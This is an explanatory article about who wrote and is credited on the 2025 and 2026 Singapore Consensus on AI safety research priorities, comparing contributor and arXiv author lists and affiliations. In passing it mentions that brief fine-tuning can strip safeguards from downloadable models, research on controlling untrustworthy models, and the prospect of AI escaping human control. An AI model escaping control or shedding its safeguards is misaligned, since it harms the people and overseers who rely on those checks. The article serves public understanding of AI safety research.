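# The authors and expert planning committee of the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research

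## How the document was written and what each kind of credit meant

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025) lists technical problems that researchers still need to solve to make general-purpose AI safe. General-purpose AI means systems, such as chatbots, that can take on many kinds of task. The list covers three areas: risk assessment, development and control. The government of Singapore published it on 8 May 2025, twelve days after a one-day conference of scientists, company researchers and officials. More than a hundred people are credited in the document, the best known being the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, and some credits carry much more weight than others.

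### From draft to publication

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes Singapore's digital industries, ran the process with support from the digital ministry. Singapore's first Conference on AI, in December 2023, produced twelve questions about AI's future. The second, on 26 April 2025, had a narrower subject and a more practical aim. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* (2025), Teo, the minister for digital development, told the guests that they were there to "co-create a roadmap for global AI safety research".

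By then, the eight scholars on the Expert Planning Committee had designed a consultation draft (a version meant for comment), which had gone out to all the participants. The committee members were Bengio, Tegmark, Dawn Song, Luke Ong, Stuart Russell, Tegan Maharaj, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin. They built on the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review of the evidence on AI risk that Bengio chairs.

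The main headings were also in place before the meeting. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Programme for SCAI 2025* (2025), last updated two days beforehand, has one session for each of the three research areas: 90 minutes on development, 90 on risk assessment and an hour on control. It also sets aside an hour for smaller groups after lunch. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended. Divided equally, the three main sessions would have given each person less than two and a half minutes to speak, so most of the detailed comment probably reached the drafters in writing. Many of the guests may already have been in Singapore for the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine-learning conference. Teo said it had drawn some 8,500 people, and thanked many in the room for joining the research week around it.

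The drafters revised the text over several rounds using participants' written and in-person comments, and IMDA released the result on 8 May. The document appeared on arXiv, the public archive of research papers, on 25 June, and a revised version followed on 30 June. arXiv's moderators screen submissions but do not peer-review them.

The first meeting took place on 26 April 2025, according to both the document and the minister's speech. IMDA's page for the following year's meeting, *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, mistakenly gives May 2025, possibly because the document was released that month. The page also calls the first meeting the "inaugural" International Scientific Exchange, while Teo called the same event the second Singapore Conference on AI.

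IMDA and its partners did not mean the May 2025 text to be final. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes itself as a "living document" and invites researchers to send in their views. A second meeting in May 2026 led to a new edition that July.

### Four kinds of credit

Membership of the planning committee is the most significant credit in the 2025 document because the committee designed the first draft. Teo also thanked the same eight people for their "intellectual rigour in shaping our programme", so they evidently helped to plan the day as well. Designing a draft doesn't necessarily mean writing every sentence, and it is unclear from the public accounts how the committee divided the writing with the people who coordinated it. MLex's summary from the day of release, *Global AI experts chart roadmap for AI safety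 in Singapore-led consensus* (2025), describes an expert committee developing the report with input from others, which is about right.

Membership of the 2026 edition's steering committee is a lesser credit than membership of the expert planning committee. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), the text went to the fourteen-member steering committee for feedback, as it did to everyone else at the conference. The paper does not credit the committee with writing a draft.

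Five people were writing coordinators in 2025: Tegmark, Sören Mindermann, Stephen Casper, Wan Sie Lee and Vanessa Wilfred. The title suggests that they collected comments and combined them into one text, but at least two of them may have done more. The research training programme MATS describes Casper as "a lead writer for the Singapore Consensus" in its profile *Stephen Casper (Cas)*, and the 2026 edition lists both Casper and Mindermann as lead writers. The two may well have done much of the writing in 2025 too, though MATS published the profile after Casper had moved to Harvard, so it could refer to the later edition.

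A contributor is anyone the document lists as a participant. The credit records that a person attended and had a chance to comment, but not how much, if anything, they added to the text. The conference website uses the word more loosely. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Wan Sie Lee* (2025) labels Lee a "Contributor", though Lee helped to coordinate the whole text.

The arXiv authors are the people named in the archive's record of the paper, and their list differs slightly from the contributor list. Formally, this is the most demanding of the four credits. The archive's rules, set out in its authorship help page, *Authority Records*, make each author responsible for the entire contents and require the submitter to make sure that all co-authors have consented. In practice, the archive relies on the submitter's word. Co-authors can choose to register as owners of a paper afterwards, and the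 archive's staff do not settle disputes over who belongs on a list.

arXiv lists the eight committee members first, in alphabetical order, then the four coordinators who were not on the committee, also in alphabetical order, and then everybody else. People will cite the work as "Bengio et al." because Bengio comes first alphabetically among the committee members, so the citation is not evidence that he wrote more than the other seven.

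### The writing coordinators

Mindermann came to the job from the International AI Safety Report, and he was still working on that project while the Singapore text was taking shape. According to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Sören Mindermann* (2025), he was working under Bengio's supervision at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, after a doctorate in machine learning at Oxford. He was scientific lead of both the interim version of the report (Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2024, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*) and the full version (Bengio, Mindermann and Privitera, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). From February to July 2025, while the team planned the next report, he was scientific adviser to Bengio, the chair, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

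He brought, first, a body of reviewed evidence. The report covers what researchers know about the risks, and the Singapore Consensus covers what they should study next. The Consensus draws on the report most clearly in its 2026 edition, where Bengio and colleagues call their document an "agenda-focused complement" to the report, take their definition of an AI system from it, and credit it with inspiring their overall structure. One chair and one scientific lead worked on both documents, so it is unsurprising that the two fit together, and the fit is weak evidence that either is right.

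His involvement did not give the Singapore Consensus the report's official standing. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, nominated the experts on the report's advisory panel. The summary of the Singapore Consensus mentions a report "backed by 33 governments", which counts those three organisations as governments. The backing is for the report, but a hurried reader could easily think it also covers the Singapore Consensus, which has no such panel.

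Casper had a similar background. At the time of the conference he was a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a research resident at the British government's AI safety institute, which tests advanced AI systems. He had also been a writer for the International AI Safety Report since its interim version. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Stephen Casper* (2025) adds that a fellowship from the Future of Life Institute supported his work. Tegmark, another of the five coordinators, helps to run that institute. This was not improper, and there is no sign that it affected the text, but it does show how small and closely connected the group that chose the wording was.

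The other two were Singapore civil servants. Lee (Lee Wan Sie, with the surname first) is IMDA's cluster director for AI governance and safety. Her duties include regulatory policy and work with other governments, according to the Singapore FinTech Festival's *Lee Wan Sie*. Wilfred is a deputy director in the same field, was on the founding team of the Singapore AI Safety Institute, and handles Singapore's dealings on AI with the United States, the European Union and several international bodies, according to her speaker's profile, Unlocking Capital for Sustainability's *Vanessa Wilfred*. She previously worked on telecommunications policy, including the national 5G network.

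People in these policy jobs helped write a document that readers tend to take as the voice of scientists, and Singapore had something to gain from it. Wilfred had described the general aim the year before in a GovInsider interview, *Vanessa Wilfred, Deputy Director, AI Governance, Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore* (2024), where she listed among her team's achievements that it had "secured Singapore's seat at the table to shape norms in AI safety globally". After the release, *Strengthening global AI Safety*, written by IMDA officials for the OECD's AI website, presented the Consensus as an international milestone and recommended it as a common roadmap for Southeast Asia, where Singapore chairs the regional working group on AI governance.

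This probably had little effect on the technical lists, which draw on earlier scientific work and on a committee of academics. It may have affected the framing more. The summary of the 2025 document opens with the claim that a "trusted ecosystem" is essential because it lets people "embrace AI with confidence" and leaves the most room for innovation. Lee's published duties include "growing the trusted AI ecosystem in Singapore", and Wilfred told GovInsider that her team wanted citizens to feel safe and confident about AI innovation. The similarity doesn't show who wrote the sentence, and many scientists would endorse it. But Singapore's government habitually talks about AI this way, and a group of researchers left to themselves might well have started with the dangers.

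Officials had a larger role in the second edition. Lee moved up to the steering committee, and Wilfred stayed on as a coordinator, joined by her IMDA colleague Erica Liaw. IMDA staff also fill four of the seven places in a separate secretariat. Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, joined Casper and Mindermann as the third lead writer.

### In whose name they took part

Both editions include a statement that contributors express their views "in their individual capacities" and do not necessarily speak for their employers. Such wording is common in documents of this kind, and it lets people from rival companies and governments take part without first clearing every line with an employer. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Participants of SCAI 2025* (2025), for instance, lists Johannes Heidecke as head of safety systems at OpenAI. His listing is evidence that a senior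 safety researcher at OpenAI took part, but it does not commit OpenAI to any of the priorities or to funding research on them.

By the document's own terms, the firms and governments agreed to nothing, though companies may well have been glad for their staff to attend. Public comment on the conference soon blurred this distinction. Tegmark told Euronews (2025) that OpenAI, Anthropic "and all these companies sent people to the Singapore conference", and spoke of a consensus on AI safety between governments and technology firms.

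The statement about individual capacity is hardest to apply to the two IMDA officials, Lee and Wilfred, because the project was also their job. Their agency called the meeting, released the document and promoted it abroad, and the essay on the OECD's website opens with its writers speaking "as representatives" of IMDA.

The Singapore Consensus names its participants because they took part in the process, so it is wrong to say that a hundred experts "signed" it, as people often say of such documents. Signatories to an open letter add their names to a fixed text, but this text was still changing when most participants dealt with it. In their accounts, the organisers mention comments and revisions, but not a vote or a step at which each person approved the final wording. The Decoder's headline, *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems*, therefore misrepresents a record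 of participation as a joint appeal. Authorship on arXiv comes closest to a signature because it requires consent, but the arXiv record dates from nearly seven weeks after the release, and the submitter was responsible for obtaining that consent.

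## The six other members of the planning committee

Bengio and Tegmark shared the planning committee with Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Luke Ong, Tegan Maharaj, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan. Xue studies public policy, and the other five come from quite different areas of computer science and engineering. Parts of the 2025 document are close to the work of each of the six, but there is no public account of who contributed which passages. A paragraph that resembles Russell's work may have come from him, from a coordinator who had read him, or from a guest's comment.

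### Russell, Song and Ong

Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. He has worked for years on the problem of machines that pursue badly stated objectives, delivering what the designer asked for at the expense of things the designer forgot to mention. In 2016 Russell and three colleagues proposed a remedy that researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a machine share the person's payoff, but at the start only the person knows what it is, and the machine has to work it out from what the person does. While the machine is unsure, it has a reason to accept correction, because a person who reaches for the off switch is giving it information about the payoff. That reason weakens as the machine becomes more confident, even though it may be wrong about the payoff.

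The 2025 *Singapore Consensus* covers assistance games in its section on specification, which means defining what a system should do. The section also includes the objection that people's preferences change and contradict each other, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what they want. Mindermann and Casper, two of the writing coordinators, each co-wrote one of the papers behind that objection.

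An older paper may have had more influence. In 2015 Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey published a list of research priorities that separated verification ("did I build the system right?") from validity ("did I build the right system?"). It also covered security and control. The 2025 document includes the same two questions, and control is one of its three areas. Software engineers had been asking both questions for decades, so the overlap doesn't prove that the 2025 document took them from the 2015 list, but Russell and Tegmark both sat on the committee that designed the 2025 draft.

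Russell spoke in New Delhi in February 2026 at a session transcribed in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). He said that learning how to build safe systems was only part of the task, and that the other part was to ensure that "those are the systems and only those systems get built". He called global coordination essential because the harms cross borders. Taken literally, the second part requires somebody with the power to stop unsafe systems. That goes well beyond the Consensus, which leaves out policy research.

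Song, also at Berkeley, works on computer security, a field whose researchers assume an opponent looking for the weakest point. In 2018 Song and colleagues showed that a few black and white stickers on a stop sign could make an image-recognition system read it as a speed limit sign. The 2025 document takes a similar approach to robustness, sorting attacks by whether the attacker has access to the model's inputs alone, to a developer's programming interface, or to the weights, the numbers that training produces. Access to the weights is the most dangerous, because a few dozen steps of further training on harmful data are often enough to undo the safeguards on a model that anyone can download.

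It is harder to say what Song wants governments to do. One indication is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science* that Song wrote with Bengio and many others. The article, which the planning committee used as a source, urged companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. That call for research funding fits a list of research priorities better than Russell's demand about which systems may exist.

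Ong works on formal methods, the use of mathematical proof to check programs. A verifier tries to prove that no input can make a program fail, given certain assumptions, rather than running the program on many inputs to look for failures. Ong's best-known result in this area, from 2006, concerns programs in which functions take other functions as inputs. He proved that, for a broad mathematical model of such programs, an algorithm can always decide whether a program has a given logical property.

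The closest parts of the 2025 document are the sections on formal verification and on systems that are "guaranteed" to be safe by design. The hope is to give AI the kind of assurance engineers expect of jet engines and nuclear reactors. The authors concede that current methods cannot support strong claims about how the most advanced models behave. For the nearer term, they suggest more modest work, such as proving that AI-written code, or the software that contains a model, meets a precise specification.

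Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and a contributor in 2025, has a more basic doubt. Speaking in Washington by video in April 2026, he cited the logicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing and concluded that "mathematically provably 100% safe AI may not apply", according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. But Turing showed only that no single method can settle every question about every program, and engineers have since proved important properties of particular programs, including compilers and the cores of operating systems. A bigger obstacle is that nobody knows how to write "does no harm" as a formula, which is also Russell's problem.

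Ong's public role is largely to build institutions. He joined Nanyang Technological University in 2022, became founding dean of its computing college in 2024, and is chief scientist of the national programme AI Singapore, according to Singapore International Cyber Week's *Prof Luke Ong*. His university also hosts the Digital Trust Centre, whose aims match those of Singapore's AI safety institute, according to Singapore AISI's *About us*. These posts suggest that he believes in publicly funded research on trustworthy AI, but they don't show whether he would favour legal limits on advanced systems, as Russell apparently does.

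### Maharaj, Zhang and Xue

Maharaj is an assistant professor of machine learning at HEC Montréal, a business school, and a member of Mila. Maharaj's stated goal, according to Mila's *Tegan Maharaj*, is to help build a "science of responsible AI development" and to use AI on problems such as climate change and epidemics. Maharaj uses AI models to analyse policies and reduce risks. Maharaj also builds test environments that imitate the conditions in which people will use a system, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Tegan MAHARAJ* (2025). According to MUTEK Forum, Maharaj's laboratory is called ERRATA ("learning from mistakes"). The profile *Tegan Maharaj* from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, lists a paper on the harms of algorithms that act with increasing independence.

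This approach involves putting a system in a realistic setting and watching what happens, so it is closer to ecology than to proof. The 2025 document comes closest to it in the sections on field tests and system safety. Developers could start with small, controlled trials and widen them gradually, as drug companies do, to catch side effects that laboratory tests miss. Field trials may also expose wrong assumptions in a proof, which covers only the cases its assumptions allow for. But someone has to be exposed to a failure before a trial can reveal it, which is tolerable for a misleading chatbot and much less so for a system that might escape control.

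Zhang is chair professor of AI science at Tsinghua University in Beijing and founding dean of its Institute for AI Industry Research. He is the committee's clearest link with industry, as a former president of Baidu, a Chinese search company that develops AI models and self-driving cars. A passage on system safety in the 2025 document matches an executive's experience. It explains that when a company discovers worrying behaviour in its own system, the danger depends partly on whether staff can raise the problem with senior managers. Another passage mentions, only as an illustration, that a self-driving car that is safe among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars. The 2026 edition puts self-driving cars outside its scope.

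Zhang's position on advanced AI is on record mainly through a 2025 joint statement on keeping such systems aligned and under human control. Bengio, Russell and the computer scientist Andrew Yao also signed it, according to a copy of the International Dialogues on AI Safety website, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The programme for ATxSG, a Singapore technology conference, lists Zhang, a former company president, and Russell, a critic of the industry, on *Building AI's Guardrails*, a panel on the practical problems of enforcing safety rules.

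Xue's background differs most from the others'. He has a doctorate in engineering and public policy from Carnegie Mellon University, taught in Washington, and returned to China in 1996. His research covers innovation policy, crisis management and global governance, and he chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Lan XUE* (2025). He is dean of Tsinghua University's Schwarzman College and of its Institute for AI International Governance, though some press reports mistakenly call him dean of the whole university.

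The 2025 document excludes policy research, and with it most of Xue's field. The technical passages closest to his field cover emergency response and society's ability to absorb shocks. The document also says that a company or country that finds a new system to be useful to criminals worldwide may have an interest in warning others. This is close to what Xue later proposed in an October 2026 essay, *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* ("The state of global AI governance and its opportunities"). He expected a channel for reporting risks from frontier models to be a priority in the first round of talks between the United States and China, and called it technical, non-political and a way to build basic trust.

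The essay's other main proposal is that countries should recognise each other's safety tests. Xue argues that each country currently uses its own methods, so nobody can check one country's verdict on a model against another's. His proposal depends on research that the Consensus lists as unfinished. Measurements of AI risk still lack standardisation, repeatability and precision, and a government has little reason to accept a foreign test result that the original laboratory might fail to reproduce.

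The essay is otherwise far from neutral. Xue describes China's governance programme as a systematic answer to the world's problems, and accuses technologically leading countries, plainly meaning the United States, of presenting a technology blockade as governance. He had also praised Chinese policy in a July interview with *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, translated by Pekingnology (2026). There he named loss of control as the most worrying kind of AI risk and said that "humanity must retain ultimate control over artificial intelligence systems". He also described AI that improves itself without human engineers as a stage to avoid, a position close to Russell's.

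### The Capitol Hill panel

Xue's best-known public appearance on AI risk in 2026 was at a discussion that the American senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill on the evening of 29 April. Xue and Zeng joined by video from China, where it was seven in the morning on 30 April. Tegmark and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, attended in person. The event lasted about 75 minutes and was unusual enough to attract a good deal of press, some of it careless. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) credits Xue with briefing the United Nations Security Council, but in the transcript it is Zeng who mentions doing so.

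Broadband Breakfast also reported that all four guests thought the gravest warnings, such as a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, were not exaggerated. Pekingnology's collection of the two Chinese guests' remarks includes an answer from Zeng on whether the warnings were exaggerated, but none from Xue. Xue, who talked about institutions, may have agreed without saying so.

Sanders asked him whether the world had come together to deal with the threat. Xue replied that it had tried, but the efforts were fragmented and not very effective. He attributed this to uncertain risks, technology that changes faster than the rules, and geopolitics that keeps the main AI powers apart. When Sanders asked about China's own regulation, Xue described what he calls agile governance. In his view, governments should act quickly and accept some gaps in the rules, which they can fix later. They should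 work with companies to identify risks and reserve heavy punishment for clear dangers to the public. Sinica's *Agile Governance*, a podcast interview with Xue, introduces him as one of the architects of the idea.

This approach differs from Russell's. Rules with gaps make sense where mistakes are small and officials can correct them, but they protect poorly against a mistake that nobody can undo. Russell's insistence that only safe systems get built suits that case better. Xue allows for firmness where the danger is clear, but he also told Sanders that people may not see AI's risks coming, and an exception for clear dangers does little about dangers that nobody recognises in time.

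Xue rejected the "inaccurate narrative" of an AI race between the two powers. He said that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe", and suggested joint work on safety standards, technology and emergency protocols. He also wanted the two countries to help poorer ones gain access to AI. The published versions of his remarks differ slightly. In Pekingnology's transcript, he calls AI a change that people must learn to "cope with", but in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), published by his institute, I-AIIG, the wording is "embrace". The difference could be due to a mishearing or later polishing.

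Critics objected to the guest list before the event began. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". A *Washington Post* editorial called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Sanders answered that if President Trump could sit down with President Xi, scientists could sit down with each other (Semafor, *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI*, 2026). Two weeks later, Trump said he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" (Wong, *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, 2026).

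Xue chairs a national expert committee and publicly promotes his government's programme, so the critics had reason to doubt his neutrality. But his case for cooperation doesn't depend on it, because an AI system that escapes control in one country could harm people in another, whoever sets the standard. Bessent's remark doesn't address that risk.

### The steering committee of 2026

All eight members of the planning committee moved to the steering committee of the 2026 edition, and six people joined them. Two of the six, Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen, were new to the project. Yao, of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua, holds the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and gives the committee a scientist from China whose prestige matches Bengio's. He also co-authored the 2024 *Science* article. Zhou comes from Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory that builds large models and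 studies their safety.

The other four had all taken part in 2025. Chris Meserole is from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading American AI companies, which are now indirectly represented on the committee. Brian Tse is from Concordia AI, which connects safety researchers in China with those abroad. Mohan Kankanhalli, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, is the host country's second academic member. Wan Sie Lee represents the organisers at IMDA.

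As a result, members working in North America no longer had a majority on the committee. In 2025 five of the eight members worked in North America, two in China and one in Singapore. In 2026 six of the fourteen worked in North America, five in China and three in Singapore. Nobody on either committee was listed with an institution in Europe, India, Japan, Africa or Latin America. All eight members in 2025 were listed under universities or research institutes, whereas the 2026 committee also included a government official, a representative of an industry body and two people from non-academic safety organisations. One of those two was Tegmark, whose affiliation changed from MIT to the Future of Life Institute.

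That change matters because IMDA organised the 2026 meeting with support from the Future of Life Institute and Concordia AI, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). Three of the fourteen committee members, five of the seven writing coordinators and the entire secretariat therefore came from the organisations behind the event. Supporters of a conference usually do much of its work, but the people who worked most closely on the wording were less independent of the hosts than readers might assume from the committee's list of professors.

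The committee's role also shrank, from designing a draft in 2025 to commenting on one in 2026. Bengio and colleagues don't name the people who prepared the later draft, though the three lead writers are the obvious candidates. The smaller role makes it much easier to assemble a larger and more mixed committee, because reviewing a draft takes a busy university dean or the head of an industry body less time than writing one.

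The 2025 edition is therefore better evidence of what Russell or Xue thinks, although the committee worked on it as a group. The 2026 list shows that they received the text and let their names be listed with it, but not that they chose its new priorities. For instance, the 2026 edition promotes societal resilience to a fourth main area, which suits Xue's interest in crisis management and Maharaj's in how systems behave once people are using them, but either of them might have first read about the change in the draft. Because the 2026 edition is an update, it keeps much of the older design. The first three areas are the same, and the two questions from Russell and Tegmark's 2015 paper are still in the glossary.

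## The contributor list and the arXiv author list compared

The 2025 *Singapore Consensus* names 113 contributors, meaning people who took part in the process, while its 2025 arXiv record names 86 authors. All 86 are also contributors, so 27 contributors are not listed as authors on arXiv. Sixteen of the 27 worked for companies or governments, and without them, some well-known organisations have no one on the arXiv list.

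### How the names add up

The document names 113 people in 119 entries, with eight under the planning committee, five under the writing coordinators and 106 under "Individual Contributors". There are six extra entries because the four coordinators from outside the committee appear again among the individual contributors and Tegmark appears in all three groups. The other seven committee members, including Bengio and Russell, appear only in the committee list at the top, so a count of the "Individual Contributors" list alone leaves them out.

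arXiv has 88 entries because Wan Sie Lee and Vanessa Wilfred each appear twice, once with the coordinators and once further down, where Lee has become "Wan Lee Sie". Casper, Mindermann and Tegmark each appear once, so somebody evidently removed the repeats for those three and missed the other two.

Some names also differ between the lists. Anu Sinha of Google DeepMind is almost certainly the Aradhana Sinha on arXiv, and Ima Bello of the Future of Life Institute is Imane Bello there. The document sorts people by first name, while arXiv sorts those below the committee and the coordinators by surname, with some mistakes. Bryan Low Kian Hsiang is under H, Wang Jingyu under J and Dong Ting under T, although their surnames are Low, Wang and Dong. The mistakes are harmless, but someone probably sorted the list in a hurry without having each author check it. After the first twelve names, a person's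 position doesn't show how much they did.

The arXiv list also changed within a week. A copy of the record from 25 June lists neither Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI nor William Tjhi of AI Singapore. Both are in the later record, so the 30 June revision apparently added them. The copy lists Wilfred only once, so the repeated entry may also date from the revision, unless the website that made the copy removed it. On this evidence, the first version had 84 authors, and Adam Kalai, a research scientist, was the only one from OpenAI.

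The participants page on the Singapore Conference on AI website has 111 entries, yet another total, so at least two of the 113 people in the document have no entry there. The organisers usually say "more than 100 participants", which is true of both figures.

### Who the 113 were

The table groups the contributors by the employer the document lists for them. A few of these classifications are debatable, such as counting the British research funder ARIA as government and AI Singapore as a research institute.

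| Group | Named in the document | Authors on arXiv | Missing from arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | 47 | 41 | 6 |
| Nonprofits and industry bodies | 26 | 21 | 5 |
| Large AI developers | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| Other companies | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| AI safety institutes | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Other government and international bodies | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| **Total** | **113** | **86** | **27** |

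Universities and research institutes had more contributors than any other type of organization, and a few institutions accounted for a large share. Tsinghua had eight contributors and MIT had six, several of them Tegmark's colleagues or students. Others included Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia and Jiajun Liu of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

The nonprofits were mostly small organisations that work almost entirely on AI risk. Some, such as METR and Apollo Research, test models for dangerous behaviour. Redwood Research develops ways to keep an untrustworthy model under control, and ControlAI campaigns for tighter rules. The nonprofits also include Schmidt Sciences, which funds research, and RAND, an American policy institute with a much wider remit.

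Six large developers had people on the list. Google DeepMind had four, OpenAI and Microsoft two each, and Anthropic, Meta and xAI one each. The eight people from other companies worked mainly for firms that test AI systems or help businesses use them. The list included nobody from Alibaba, Huawei or any other large Chinese AI company.

Nine of the people from government came from the AI safety institutes of Britain, Japan, South Korea, France and Singapore. Seven more came from Singapore's ministry and agencies. The rest included one official each from the EU's AI Office, a Dutch ministry and the OECD. The only American public employee was Jiahao Chen, who worked for New York City. Nobody on the list came from the US federal body that tests advanced AI.

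Fifteen people worked for Chinese institutions: the eight from Tsinghua, two each from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, and one from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. About twenty worked for institutions in Singapore. The document gives a total of 11 countries without naming them. Ten are clear from the employers: the United States, Britain, Canada, China, Singapore, Japan, South Korea, France, Australia and the Netherlands. Chile may be the eleventh, since Nayat Sanchez-Pi's listing includes the Chilean branch of Inria, a French research institute.

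### The 27 people missing from arXiv

Erik Jones was the only contributor from Anthropic and Elizabeth Hilbert the only one from Meta. Neither is an arXiv author, so the arXiv list includes nobody from either company. It also leaves out both contributors from Japan's AI safety institute and the only contributors from the OECD, RAND and the Frontier Model Forum.

Other organisations are only partly represented on the arXiv list. It includes Sinha and Noah Goodman from Google DeepMind but not their colleagues Dennis Duan and Jong Lee. From Britain's AI safety institute, it includes Martin Soto but not Tammy Masterson or Freya Hempleman. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Freya HEMPLEMAN* (2025) labels Hempleman a "Contributor" and gives the job as international lead in the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report. The arXiv list therefore omits someone who worked on the report that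 the Singapore Consensus builds on. It includes both people from OpenAI, both from Microsoft and both from South Korea's institute.

The academics who are missing include Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon and two of the six people from MIT, Shayne Longpre and Lily Sun. Overall, though, academics were much more likely to be authors than people from companies and governments. Of the 113 contributors, 40 are from companies and governments, and 16 of those (40%) are missing. The other 73 are from universities, research institutes and nonprofits, and 11 of those (15%) are missing. Excluding the twelve committee members and coordinators, who were always likely to be authors, changes the figures only slightly, to 42% and 17%. A difference that large would seldom arise by chance, although with only 27 people missing, a few different decisions would have narrowed it a good deal.

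Nobody has published an explanation for the gaps. The consent rule in *Authority Records* means the submitter should have left off anybody who had not agreed in time, but a refusal, an unanswered email and a clerical error would all leave the same gap. Heidecke and Tjhi were apparently missing on 25 June but present on 30 June, so at least two of the original gaps were temporary.

Being among the 27 does not mean that someone objected to the paper. Three of them worked for the host government: Andrea Phua and Ruimin He at the digital ministry, and Ong Chen Hui at IMDA. Another, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, joined the steering committee a year later. The pattern also doesn't follow the political divide between China and the West, as 14 of the 15 people from Chinese institutions are arXiv authors. The exception is Jingren Wang of Shanghai AI Lab, whose colleague Chaochao Lu is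 an author.

### The names in the 2026 edition

The 2026 edition is also on arXiv, with Tegmark among its authors. Bengio and colleagues give a fuller list of participants in the document itself, naming 120 people from 13 countries: 14 on the steering committee, seven writing coordinators, seven in the secretariat and 94 other contributors. Those figures add up to 122 because Erica Liaw and Kwan Yee Ng each have two roles.

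Only 36 of the 120 had been named in 2025. All twelve of the original committee members and coordinators returned, compared with 24 of the other 101 contributors (24%). Among those 101, arXiv authors were only slightly more likely to return (19 of 74, or 26%) than people missing from the arXiv list (5 of 27, or 19%).

The organisations changed less than the people. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had staff on both lists, but none of their ten contributors from 2025 returned. The British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes also took part both times, with different people each time. Of the eleven people from large developers in 2025, only Dan Hendrycks returned, and his affiliation changed from xAI to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. xAI had nobody on the 2026 list.

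| Company | Contributors in 2025 | Of these, on arXiv | Contributors in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Meta | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| xAI | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 0 | – | 1 |
| Ant Group | 0 | – | 1 |
| ByteDance | 0 | – | 1 |
| Huawei | 0 | – | 1 |

The four large Chinese companies are the most important addition. In 2025 the Chinese contributors were nearly all academics or staff of research institutes, and the firms that build and sell many of China's models had no one there. The American developers also went from eleven people to six, so the two countries' companies were much closer to equal numbers in 2026. But each of the four Chinese companies had only one person, and Baidu, Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) were still missing.

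Twenty-two people came from Chinese institutions, up from 15. Tsinghua's count fell from eight to three, while Shanghai AI Lab's rose from two to five. Two people came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, which gave the Chinese group a link to government that it had lacked. Zeng Yi, one of the best-known Chinese scientists on the 2025 list, was not on the new one.

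Several of the most technical nonprofits also had people on the 2025 list but none on the 2026 list: METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research, Transluce and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. METR's Sami Jawhar returned under a new employer, Trajectory Labs. FAR.AI and Palisade Research, which also do technical work, had people on both lists. Many of the nonprofit newcomers work on policy or diplomacy, including people from the Brookings Institution, the Partnership on AI and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, although the document is still a list of technical research problems.

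Four people came from AI safety institutes, down from nine, and nobody was listed under the French or Singaporean institute. There was still no one from the American federal government. The new participants included one official each from India's Ministry of Electronics and IT and the United Nations Development Programme. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, was also new.

Some of the other affiliations changed because people moved jobs. Mindermann went from Mila to Cambridge. MIT went from six contributors to none, with Casper at Harvard and Tegmark listed under the Future of Life Institute, although both were still closely involved. Cyrus Hodes, who was listed under an investment firm in 2025, was listed under AI Safety Connect, which brings officials and researchers together.

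The three organisations behind the 2026 meeting supplied 21 of the 120 names: ten from IMDA, seven from the Future of Life Institute and four from Concordia AI. The same three supplied nine of the 113 names in 2025. Part of the increase is because only the new edition lists its secretariat. Without the five people credited only as secretariat, the organisers' share is 16 of 115, or about one in seven, up from about one in thirteen in 2025.

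## Does the range of names show that experts agree?

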